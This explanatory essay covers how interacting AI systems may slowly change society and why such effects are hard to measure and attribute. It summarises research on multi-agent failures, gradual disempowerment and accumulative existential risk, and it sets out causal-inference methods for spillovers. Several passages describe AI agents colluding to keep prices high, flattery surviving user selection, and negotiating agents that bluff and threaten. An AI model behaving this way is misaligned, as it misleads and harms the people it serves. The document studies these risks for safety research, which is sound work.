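# Predicting and tracing the slow, indirect effects of interacting AI systems on society

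## What makes these effects hard to foresee and to trace

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act on one another's output. A shop's pricing program responds to a competitor's pricing program, and a chatbot learns from text that other chatbots wrote. Some of these systems are AI agents, which take actions toward a goal with limited supervision. Over years, the combined activity of AI systems may change people's skills, health, income, relationships or influence over decisions, even if no single system causes the change. Some researchers fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Milder outcomes, including good ones, raise the same practical question of how to predict such changes or trace their causes in time to act.

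### An invented case

Suppose that in one country, several firms sell assistants that write job applications, and others sell assistants that screen them for employers. Each product works as intended. The screening assistants learn from past hiring decisions, and because most successful letters now come from writing assistants, they rank that polished style above the plainer letters people wrote themselves. Applicants notice and rely more on writing assistants, and teachers see less point in assigning essays. Ten years later, far fewer young adults can write a clear page without help.

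The applicant who saves an evening's work feels a direct effect. An indirect effect reaches people through intermediate steps, and it can reach people who never use the technology. For example, a pupil without an assistant also learns less if the school has stopped teaching composition.

The case also contains an interaction effect. Suppose researchers could run the country's history four times (the numbers, like the country, are invented). With neither kind of assistant, 60% of school-leavers write well unaided. The figure is 55% with writing assistants alone, 58% with screening assistants alone, and 40% with both. The separate losses of 5 and 2 points add up to 7, but the loss with both is 20. The other 13 points arise because the two kinds of system change each other's behaviour, and a safety test of either product by itself would miss them.

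A real education ministry can observe only one history, in which test scores fall. Detection means showing that scores have fallen by more than their normal variation. Attribution means showing what caused the fall and how much of the fall that cause explains. This requires an estimate of the counterfactual, the scores that pupils would have achieved without the supposed cause. The ministry could easily detect the fall but fail to attribute it, because the curriculum, phones and much else will also have changed over the same decade.

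### What counts as human development

Whether the loss of unaided writing matters depends on what one thinks makes a life go better. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach judges a society by what its people are really able to do and be. Similarly, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) defines human development as "a process of enlarging people's choices". Here the term covers people's health, knowledge, income and real freedom to shape their lives, across a population. By that standard, the invented case is partly a gain, because someone with a reliable assistant can do things they couldn't do before. It becomes a problem if that person can no longer manage without the assistant or has no say in how it works.

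The standard yardstick is the UN's Human Development Index (HDI). UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set out the method, which begins by putting each quantity on a scale from 0 to 1:

dimension index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For health, the quantity is life expectancy at birth, between 20 and 85 years. The education index averages two scores, one for the years of schooling that children can expect (maximum 18) and one for the years that adults have completed (maximum 15). Income is gross national income per person, between $100 and $75,000, on a logarithmic scale, because each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices:

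HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

Benin's indices for 2023 were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which give an HDI of 0.515. Even a grave event, such as a one-year fall in life expectancy, would lower the HDI by only about 0.004 under the same formula. The HDI is a slow variable, meaning a quantity that normally changes little from year to year.

The HDI would give poor warning of the harm in the job-application case. Its education component measures years of schooling but not skills, so a generation that spent twelve years in school without learning to write would score the same as one that learned. If the assistants raised national income, the index would rise. It also omits agency, people's power to act on their own aims. UNDP acknowledges on its page *Human Development Index (HDI)* that the index does not reflect empowerment, inequality or human security.

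### The Collingridge dilemma

Better measures would help with a problem that long predates AI, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Nobody can predict a technology's effects well until people use it widely, and by then it is entrenched and changing it is slow and expensive. In year one of the invented case, a regulator could have told screening firms to disregard style at little cost, but had no evidence for doing so. By year ten the evidence exists, but employers have long since let their recruiters go.

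One response is the precautionary principle. Its strict form holds a technology back until its developers prove it harmless, and critics reply that almost nothing new could meet that test. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development sets out a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

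Collingridge preferred disciplined trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs and decentralised decisions, so that mistakes do little damage and people learn from them quickly. This seems sensible for most technologies, but it assumes that a mistake shows up soon after the trial, which isn't true of a harm that takes ten years to appear.

### How the problem entered the AI literature

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is mainly about human extinction. Among the social conditions that could make extinction more likely, it lists "human enfeeblement", in which assistance or interference from AI systems makes people physically or mentally weaker. Critch and Krueger reasoned that people and institutions with impaired judgement might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations.

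As a safeguard, Critch and Krueger proposed collectively agreed metrics of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills, alongside continued tracking of physical health, so that someone would notice the onset of a widespread decline. The nearest existing research dealt with the internet and older media, and they noted that much of it was observational. Researchers had mostly compared heavy and light users instead of assigning people to use a technology or go without. Because heavy users may differ from light users in many other ways, Critch and Krueger thought it hard to draw clear policy advice from this work.

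The same report explains why making each AI system serve its user well would not be enough to prevent these effects. If developers made a breakthrough in building a system that serves one person and released several such systems to different people, many people and systems would immediately be interacting. The research behind each product would not have accounted for how they affect one another. Critch and Krueger also listed enfeeblement as a possible side effect of success, because users hand over more tasks to a system that serves them better.

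The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also warned of enfeeblement, in which people could lose the know-how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) builds on his account and argues that the deeper loss would be in people's capacity to work out what matters to them and to coordinate around it. If that is right, tests of literacy and working memory would measure only part of the decline, and it is not obvious how to measure the rest.

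Key evidence is missing even for the effects that can be measured: according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), no study has followed the same people through several years of AI use while measuring their attention or their ability to compose text. The paper treats this gap as more troubling than reassuring, although it is not evidence for either view. *Brainrot* (2026) covers the broader question of how smartphones, search engines and generative AI affect memory and attention, and describes the field as highly contested. Some researchers warn of systemic decline, while others see these technologies as tools that extend what people can know.

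### Four separate difficulties

These effects are hard to foresee and trace because they are delayed, many systems contribute to them, other causes could explain them, and there is no unexposed group for comparison. Each problem calls for a different remedy, so it helps to consider them separately.

**Delay.** Slow change can take years to distinguish from measurement error. Suppose the share of young adults who write well falls by half a percentage point a year, and each annual survey has a standard error of 1.5 points. Two surveys must then differ by about 4.2 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the decline takes more than eight years to grow that large. Fitting a trend line through every annual survey shortens the wait to about seven years. Both calculations assume that measurement began before the decline did. If it began later, the early part of the decline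 goes unrecorded.

Responsibility is hard to assign when many systems contribute to a harm. People ordinarily judge whether a product is responsible by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. In the job-application case, it would have happened without any one of the products, because if one screening firm closed, employers would buy from its rivals. The relevant records are also held by different companies, and keeping track is hard enough inside one organisation. In a survey of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, reported in The National's *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (2026), only 10% said they could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent within one to two hours. Dataiku, which commissioned the survey, sells AI software and has an interest in the problem looking large. Still, containing an agent known to misbehave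 is easier than tracing a social trend to hundreds of agents that are all working normally.

Human development has slowed while AI has spread, but the timing is only weak evidence that AI contributed, because the slowdown has other possible causes. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI in 2025 at just 0.001, against about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, this is the slowest progress since the index began. The foreword to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) had already noted that AI was advancing rapidly while human development stalled, but it also pointed to the lack of a clear recovery from Covid-19. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns*, the press release for the 2026 report, adds conflict, food insecurity and climate volatility. These figures don't show whether AI contributed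 to the slowdown.

Changes in test scores are similarly hard to explain. IQ scores rose through most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect) and have since stalled or fallen in several rich countries. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that these declines began before AI was in wide use and that technology alone cannot account for them. *The Memory Paradox* (2025) emphasizes what schools teach and practise. In France, scores for vocabulary, comprehension and general information fell most, while memory span held steady and processing speed rose slightly, roughly what one would expect if schools had stopped drilling knowledge. But the paper also suggests that people rely too much on their devices, which could produce much the same pattern. Any effect of AI would come on top of a decline that was already under way.

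The cleanest way to estimate what would have happened without AI is to look at similar people it did not reach, but such people are getting scarce. *Češi ve velkém objevují umělou inteligenci* (Centrum.cz, 2026) reports Czech Statistical Office figures on the use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The share of 16- to 24-year-olds using it rose from 78% in 2025 to over 90% in 2026, while the share among people over 65 rose from 4% to 17%. Retired people make a poor comparison group for students. Working-age non-users are not a fair sample either, because 63% of Czech workers with a university degree use AI, compared with 14% of those with basic schooling. Non-users are also affected by other people's use. In the invented case, the applicant who writes her own letter still has to get it past the screening assistants.

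### How widely people and firms use AI

The number of non-users left to serve as a comparison group depends on what counts as use. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults have tried generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% use it every day. CCIA is a trade association for computer and communications firms. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) covers only chatbots, and reports that about half of US adults use them. Stanford University's AI Index puts use at 28.3% of the US population, as reported in Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026). Differences of definition probably explain much of the spread, but a researcher relating AI use to a social outcome still has to pick one of these numbers, and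 the largest is more than twice the smallest.

Intensive use is much rarer. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) summarises a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with Ipsos and Google. The survey covered nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, 60% to 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% of individuals use it daily for work. Researchers can therefore still compare light users with heavy users, even where they cannot make comparisons with people who never use AI.

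Agents are at an earlier stage, and most of the figures come from companies that sell software or advice. In the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 US business leaders between April and June 2026 and found that 15% had scaled deployments in which multiple agents work together, while 42% were still testing small numbers of agents (as reported in News Anyway, 2026, *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds*). In the Dataiku survey, 9% of chief information officers said their organisations run more than 500 agents. According to Exame, the AI Index finds that agent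 use is still below 10% in most business functions.

All of these figures describe agents inside organisations. Interaction effects depend most on how often one organisation's agents act on the output of another's, and none of the surveys' headline numbers measures this.

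## Theories of how interacting AI systems change society slowly

Nobody yet counts how often one organisation's AI agents act on another's output, so expectations about the long-run effects rest mostly on theory. Some researchers start with how AI systems behave together and reason from there to the effects on society. Others start with institutions, such as labour markets and governments, and ask what would happen to them if AI did most of the work.

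*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest account of how AI systems behave together. It describes three ways a group of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

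They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely:

- Some agents know things that others don't.
- Small changes spread through a network and alter how the whole network behaves.
- Training or competition favours bad traits.
- Agents' reactions to one another become unstable.
- Agents cannot make promises that others trust.
- A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
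- Attackers exploit the connections between agents.

These conditions overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. Some of the resulting failures are fast. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because automated traders were reacting to one another. But several of the same mechanisms can work over years.

### Small errors that add up

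Information often changes as it passes from one system to the next. Suppose a report says that a new railway will cost £100 million. Ten AI systems summarise, translate or rewrite the report in turn, and each shifts the stated cost by 2% (the case is invented). Each system would pass a test that allows errors of up to 5%. If all ten push the figure upward, readers at the end of the chain see a cost of about £122 million:

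1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

If each system is equally likely to push the figure up or down, independently of the others, many of the errors cancel. The typical error then grows only with the square root of the number of steps:

2% × √10 ≈ 6%

About a third of these chains would still end outside the 5% tolerance. To guarantee that a chain of ten systems stays within that tolerance, each system would have to keep its error below about 0.5%.

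The contrast is sharper for a whole society, where people get their news through many different chains. With independent errors, some readers see a figure that is too high and others one that is too low, so the public's average estimate stays about right. With a shared tilt, everyone makes the same mistake, and checking a second source doesn't reveal it. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between any two systems' tilts, the typical total is roughly:

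2% × √(10 × (1 + 9r))

Even a modest correlation of 0.3 doubles the typical error, from 6% to 12%.

There is reason to expect some correlation between agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so many agents sold under different names may run on the same few models. Developers also train on overlapping data, and increasingly on text generated by other models. New developers have recently produced cheaper models of similar quality, which could add variety, but less if they train on the same data.

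In a small test by Hammond and colleagues, repeatedly rewriting news articles reduced the share of factual questions a model answered correctly from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version. Instructions can degrade in the same way when one agent delegates a task to another, which then delegates part of it again.

Großmann (2026) makes a more general version of this point in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Großmann argues that even if each AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, the group they form may not be, and can cause harm.

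### Selection and feedback

A chain of ten systems can finish its work in seconds, but the change is slow when each step is a new generation of models. The market then also affects which traits survive. Hammond and colleagues use the term "selection pressure" for anything that determines which traits spread. These pressures include training and the choices of developers, customers and regulators. For example, even if no customer asks for flattery, a preference for assistants that agree with them gives developers a reason to keep the flattering versions.

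Competition between agents can have a similar effect. A firm that keeps whichever negotiating agent beats its rivals' agents may end up with one that bluffs and threatens. Such traits could spread much faster than they would in a biological population, because developers can copy or rewrite software almost instantly. But they won't necessarily spread without limit, since bluffing works best when most other agents are trusting and becomes less effective once everyone expects it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Hammond and colleagues suggest studying AI agents with the same mathematics.

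Selection often combines with a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. In the job-application case, the screening assistants learn from letters that their earlier choices made more polished. Other loops dampen change, as a thermostat does.

A gradual cause can also have an abrupt effect. Adding connections to a network one at a time may make little difference until the whole network suddenly behaves differently, a change physicists call a phase transition. Yearly statistics might show almost nothing until then.

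### Declining quality and concentrated power

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS looked for patterns of this kind that could harm a large part of society. One is "collective quality deterioration", in which AI systems supply one another with training data and all get worse. Language models sometimes invent facts. If developers train new models on unchecked web text, those models learn the inventions and add their own. If people correct the text first, the loop can stay stable.

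How serious this is remains unsettled. Hammond and colleagues cite preliminary work suggesting that worries about training on AI output may be overblown. The severity probably depends largely on how much human-written or human-checked text remains in the training data.

In another pattern, "power imbalance", a small group of AI agents controls a larger group by communicating with it. Darius and colleagues base this on experiments in which agents built on the same model settled on shared names for things. Once a minority using a different name reached a critical size, everyone else switched to that name. Such power over other agents becomes power over people only if someone controls the influential agents and the others do things that matter to people. Hammond and colleagues describe another way power could become concentrated. If AI systems deal mainly with each other because they are faster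 or cheaper than people, a few systems could become more central than anyone intended.

Darius and colleagues' most developed example of a slow social harm is set in a welfare state:

1. One agency's system labels an applicant "high risk", perhaps because of where she lives, and passes the label to other agencies.
2. Their systems use similar data and reach the same verdict, which officials take as confirmation.
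3. Extra checks on people like her turn up more infractions, and these seem to justify further checks.
4. People who expect trouble stop applying for help.
5. The agencies read the fall in applications as a fall in need, and cut the budget.

By the end, applications and spending are both down, which could easily be mistaken for success. The scenario is a projection that draws on real scandals, such as those over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods, and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Those cases show that automated decisions can do serious harm and destroy trust, but not that interaction among AI agents would produce the whole sequence.

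### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and these institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people believe them and pass them on. The paper argues that AI could weaken this dependence by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. People's deliberate influence would then weaken too, because a strike achieves little if the employer can run the business without the strikers.

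In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Most people can influence what companies produce because they earn wages and spend them. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want. This shift could start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If people expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it, as when the teachers in the invented case stop assigning essays, and that makes the replacement more likely.

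The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues reason that harmful ideologies have so far been limited because communities that adopt very destructive ones tend to fail, and the ideas disappear with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to each other could remove that limit.

Oil states offer a precedent for governments that depend less on their citizens. They rely less on taxing them, and political scientists have argued that this makes these governments less accountable. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one, so losing this dependence on citizens may matter most where other checks on a government's power are weak.

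Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions might not correct one another. If a government taxed the profits from AI and shared them out, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue, so the economic problem would become a political one. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, so people's loss of influence in the economy would reduce their influence in politics and culture.

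In the milder outcome, people grow richer but gradually lose influence. Income and health could both improve, which would raise the Human Development Index despite this loss, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence separately, with indicators such as AI's share of GDP. In the extreme outcome, people can no longer secure basic necessities, and they think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

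Much of the argument depends on whether AI can replace people in nearly every role. Labour's share of US income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through several waves of automation, because people moved into work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may compete with people at almost all mental work, including the new jobs they would otherwise move into. The conclusion is much weaker if employers still need people for substantial areas of work.

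It is also difficult to judge whether institutions still serve people if AI changes what people want. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". People might be content with arrangements they would have rejected ten years earlier, and a satisfaction survey would show no problem.

### Accumulating harms and processes without a leader

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a related theory in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. Jedlička (2026) summarises her scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* as a combination of manipulation, security threats, surveillance, declining trust, economic instability and rights violations. Together these leave society less able to recover, until a chain of events causes it to collapse.

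Kasirzadeh expects accumulating harm to make society cope worse with each successive shock. Under gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, society might run very smoothly while its citizens have no influence. A long period of calm and prosperity would therefore be evidence against Kasirzadeh's theory, but not against gradual disempowerment.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES report on enfeeblement, offered an explanation of why nobody would stop such a process in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In its scenario, companies automate their management one after another, trade increasingly among themselves, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. No company intends this, and if one withdrew, its competitors would take its place.

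Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when a participant drops out, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who the participants are. The screening firms in the job-application case are in the same position. If Critch is right, correcting one company's systems would achieve little, and a remedy would have to bind all competitors at once.

### Would people resist?

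Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protests, strikes and laws that could slow or reverse the trend. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, screenwriters in the United States went on strike, partly to demand rules on AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

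Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and rules. People may also react to what they expect AI to do long before it does it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions are strong enough to redirect the development of AI itself. A prediction of disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it.

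The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss regulation and redistribution at length. They reply that those who resist will lose out to competitors who don't, and that governments with AI-run surveillance and security forces could suppress protest. But this argument is about incentives and does little to explain when protest movements succeed.

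Jedlička's own examples are not very reassuring either, because the Luddites and the Swing rioters had little lasting effect and mechanisation went ahead. He presents such cases as illustrations. He accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that suppressing a revolt may strengthen the existing order.

A more basic problem with relying on resistance is that people protest when they feel a loss and know whom to blame, but slow, indirect effects have no clear moment of loss or obvious culprit. Jedlička himself observes that the politics of layoffs depend on whom the public holds responsible, whether or not AI caused the layoffs. A backlash might therefore miss harms that AI caused or respond to ones it didn't.

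### Would slow adoption leave time to adapt?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, which would give institutions time to respond.

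In the surveys described earlier, daily use of generative AI for work is still rare, but the share of US adults who have tried it has grown quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that trying a chatbot is very different from reorganising a business around it, which seems right. But some indirect effects require much less change. A school might stop teaching composition because its pupils have chatbots at home, even if it has changed nothing else.

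Extra time also helps only if people can tell that something is going wrong. Fires and shocks from electricity usually had an obvious cause, so engineers and regulators could learn from each accident. A decline in writing skills over ten years gives no such signal. Slow adoption may even make the effect harder to find, because a smaller yearly change is easier to mistake for normal variation. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require rapid progress, since Kulveit and colleagues built their argument around incremental improvements.

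Narayanan and Kapoor also take inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust seriously as risks of AI. They differ mainly in expecting that existing institutions can manage these risks if governments strengthen them.

### What interaction could improve

The same mechanisms that compound mistakes among interacting AI systems can also correct them, provided that the systems differ and somebody compares their answers. If the ten systems in the railway example estimated the cost separately, with independent errors of 2%, the average of their estimates would typically be off by only about 0.6%. If all ten had the same 2% bias, the average would still be off by 2%.

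Hammond and colleagues deliberately focus on risks, but they also list possible gains, including better cooperation, greater robustness and a wider spread of AI's benefits. They give the example of private information. A buyer may not trust what a seller says about a used car, so a sale that would suit both falls through. Developers could build an AI system that reliably deletes any confidential information it receives, whereas people cannot forget at will. Such a system could help two parties reach an agreement without exposing their secrets.

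Darius and colleagues describe electricity networks in which household agents could run washing machines and charge batteries when demand is low, which would save money and make the grid more stable. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that AI could provide tutoring and therapy on a scale that human professionals cannot match, and could make public services more efficient. These gains might build up as slowly as the harms and be just as hard to trace, so monitoring only for harm would be misleading.

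### What the theories predict

The theories mostly predict the direction of change under particular conditions. They predict that errors will grow when systems that share a bias pass work along in long chains, and will mostly cancel when the systems differ. They also predict that training on AI output will lower quality most where nobody checks the text. Citizens are expected to lose influence fastest in countries where the government comes to rely on AI companies for revenue and has few other checks on its power. If governments in that position stayed just as responsive to voters, that would be evidence against the theory of gradual disempowerment.

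None of the theories gives a reliable estimate of how large the effects are. Even in the invented railway example, where the number of systems and the size of each tilt are known, the total ranges from about 6% to 22% depending on how similar the systems are. In real cases, the number of systems, the size of each tilt and the similarity between systems are all uncertain.

The theories don't include dates either, and the early signs may be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Early wage growth would therefore fit both gradual disempowerment and the view that AI is a normal technology.

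## What it takes to show that AI interaction caused a change

Tracking wages or test scores as AI spreads cannot show which theory is right, because nobody can observe how they would have changed without AI. The standard statistical way to define this missing comparison works well for many medicines, but much less well for a technology whose effects pass from one user to another.

### Potential outcomes

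Suppose a pupil called Ana may or may not use a writing assistant for a year. Let Y(1) be the score she would then get on an unaided writing test if she used it, and Y(0) her score if she didn't. These are her potential outcomes, and the assistant's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, but researchers can estimate the average effect by deciding at random which pupils get the assistant:

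average causal effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over all pupils. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so the difference in their scores is a fair estimate of the effect. This avoids the problem Critch and Krueger saw in research on older media, where heavy users may have differed from light users from the start.

The formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which *Causal Inference in the Presence of Interference in Sponsored Search Advertising* calls the "stable unit treatment value assumption" or, informally, "no interference". If Ana's score also depends on which of her classmates use an assistant, her two potential outcomes become one for every possible combination of users. In a class of 30, that is 2^30, or more than a billion.

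Interaction among AI systems breaks this assumption almost by definition, because if one system's output changes what another does, one person's use changes what other people encounter. In the job-application case, each polished letter shifts which letters the screening assistants rate highly, and this also affects applicants who write their own. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review of the statistical methods, gives learning agents that make decisions in connected populations as one example of spillover.

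The exposure also has to mean roughly the same thing for everyone, an assumption known as consistency. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that an exposure may vary in form as long as the variation doesn't meaningfully change its effect. A course of antibiotics comes close to meeting this condition, but "using an AI assistant" doesn't, because developers keep replacing the underlying models. A pupil who starts a two-year trial with one product may finish it with a very different one. Researchers could keep the same version throughout, but by the end they would be studying a product that few people still use.

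### An ordinary trial can miss most of the effect

An invented example shows how much spillovers can matter. Suppose each pupil's writing score is:

score = a − 1 × (own use) − 3 × (share of people who use)

Here a is the average score in a world without the technology, own use is 1 for users and 0 for everyone else, and the share runs from 0 to 1. Users lose one point because they practise less. Everyone, including non-users, also loses up to three points as assistants spread, perhaps because schools teach less composition.

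| Share who use | Non-users' score | Users' score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | a | no users | a |
| 50% | a − 1.5 | a − 2.5 | a − 2 |
| 100% | no non-users | a − 4 | a − 4 |

When half of pupils use the technology, users score 1 point below non-users, and even a perfectly randomised trial would find only that difference. But the average score is 2 points below what it would be without the technology, and with universal use it would be 4 points below. Other people's use lowers both groups' scores by 1.5 points, so this loss disappears when researchers subtract one group's score from the other's, however many pupils they recruit.

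The trial correctly estimates what Ana loses by using an assistant while everyone else carries on as before. That is useful to Ana, but an education ministry needs to know what happens when the whole country starts using assistants.

*Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference* (2021) connects the two questions. The average direct effect is how much people's own treatment changes their outcome, and the average indirect effect is how much other people's treatment changes it. If researchers assign treatment to each person independently at random, the two add up to the total effect of changing how many people receive it. In the example, −1 and −3 add up to −4, the loss from moving everyone from no use to full use. If the outcome did not change linearly with the share of users, the sum would apply only to a small change around the current level of use.

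A trial can show that an AI assistant benefits its users even when widespread use leaves everyone worse off. Suppose using an assistant adds 1 point to an applicant's success in finding work, but every applicant loses more points as more people use one, up to 3 points when everybody does. Each applicant does better by using one, whatever the others do, and a trial comparing users with non-users would show a benefit of 1 point. Once everybody uses one, they are all 2 points worse off than when nobody did.

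### Randomising the share of users

*Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) addressed this problem with infectious diseases in mind, where one person's vaccination can protect others. The remedy is to randomise twice. Researchers first randomly assign whole groups, such as towns, to different levels of saturation, the share of people who use the technology. They then randomly choose which people in each town receive it.

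This makes it possible to compare non-users in a town with 50% use with non-users in a town with none. Neither group uses the technology, so a systematic difference between them must come from other people's use. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined for such an experiment. In the writing example, at 50% use, they are:

- **Direct effect:** a user compared with a non-user in the same town (−1).
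- **Indirect effect:** a non-user compared with a non-user in a town without the technology (−1.5).
- **Total effect:** a user compared with a non-user in a town without the technology (−2.5).
- **Overall effect:** the town's average compared with the average in a town without the technology (−2).

Researchers usually assume that indirect effects depend only on what fraction of a group uses a system, not on who the users are. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* points out that without this assumption, there are so many possible indirect effects that estimating any of them is difficult. The assumption is doubtful for AI. A town's largest employer adopting a screening assistant probably affects applicants more than ten small shops adopting one. Researchers can give large adopters more weight, but they need to know in advance what makes an adopter influential.

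These experiments also need many groups. Suppose towns' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points for reasons unrelated to AI. With five towns at 0% use and five at 50%, researchers would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the 1.5-point spillover at the usual 5% level, however many pupils they tested in each town. With 20 towns at each level, the chance rises to about two in three.

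### An experiment in French labour markets

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to test whether a French job-search programme created additional employment or just helped some applicants get ahead of others. The government was paying private agencies to give intensive support to graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months.

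The researchers divided 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered the programme: none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start.

After eight months, people offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who weren't offered it, which would have looked like a success in an ordinary trial. But the people who weren't offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without the programme. Compared with people in those areas, people offered the programme were only about 0.3 points more likely to have a stable job (the figures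 are rounded), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By twelve months, even the advantage over people in the same area had gone.

The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level, and it came mainly from men, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. The pattern across labour markets is more persuasive. The loss was 7.7 points among people looking for work during the 2008 recession in areas that already had high unemployment, while elsewhere it was about 1 point and not significant. We would expect this if, when jobs are scarce, help with job hunting mostly changes who gets a job.

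Only about 35% of those offered the programme enrolled, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated its effect on participants. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found stable work because of the programme, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 non-participants in the same areas missed out on stable work because of it. They caution against taking the net loss of 12 jobs seriously, because the margin of error includes zero. But if they had ignored displacement, they would have estimated a gain of 57 jobs.

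Even with 235 areas, the researchers couldn't tell whether displacement grew as they offered the programme to more people. One reason is that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering the programme to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers who were offered it by only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers also had no data on how the programme affected people who weren't eligible. Similar limits would matter for AI, because several of the theories predict that effects will change sharply at some level of use, and finding that level would take more statistical power than this experiment had.

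### Systems that operate everywhere

The design assumes that the groups don't affect one another. That was reasonable for the French labour markets, where only 17% of eligible young people who found a job in a given quarter had to move for it. As Crépon and colleagues note, any spillover between areas would have led them to underestimate displacement. Some technologies, such as the software that sets petrol prices, also operate in fairly separate local markets, but many AI systems operate nationally or globally.

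A ministry could, in principle, keep writing assistants out of randomly chosen towns, but pupils there would still learn from national textbooks and later apply to employers whose screening assistants were trained on letters from all over the country. Suppose 80% of the effect of other people's use comes from the country as a whole and 20% from the pupil's own town. Non-users in towns with 50% use would then score only 0.3 points below non-users in towns with none, and the researchers would estimate the spillover at a fifth of its true size.

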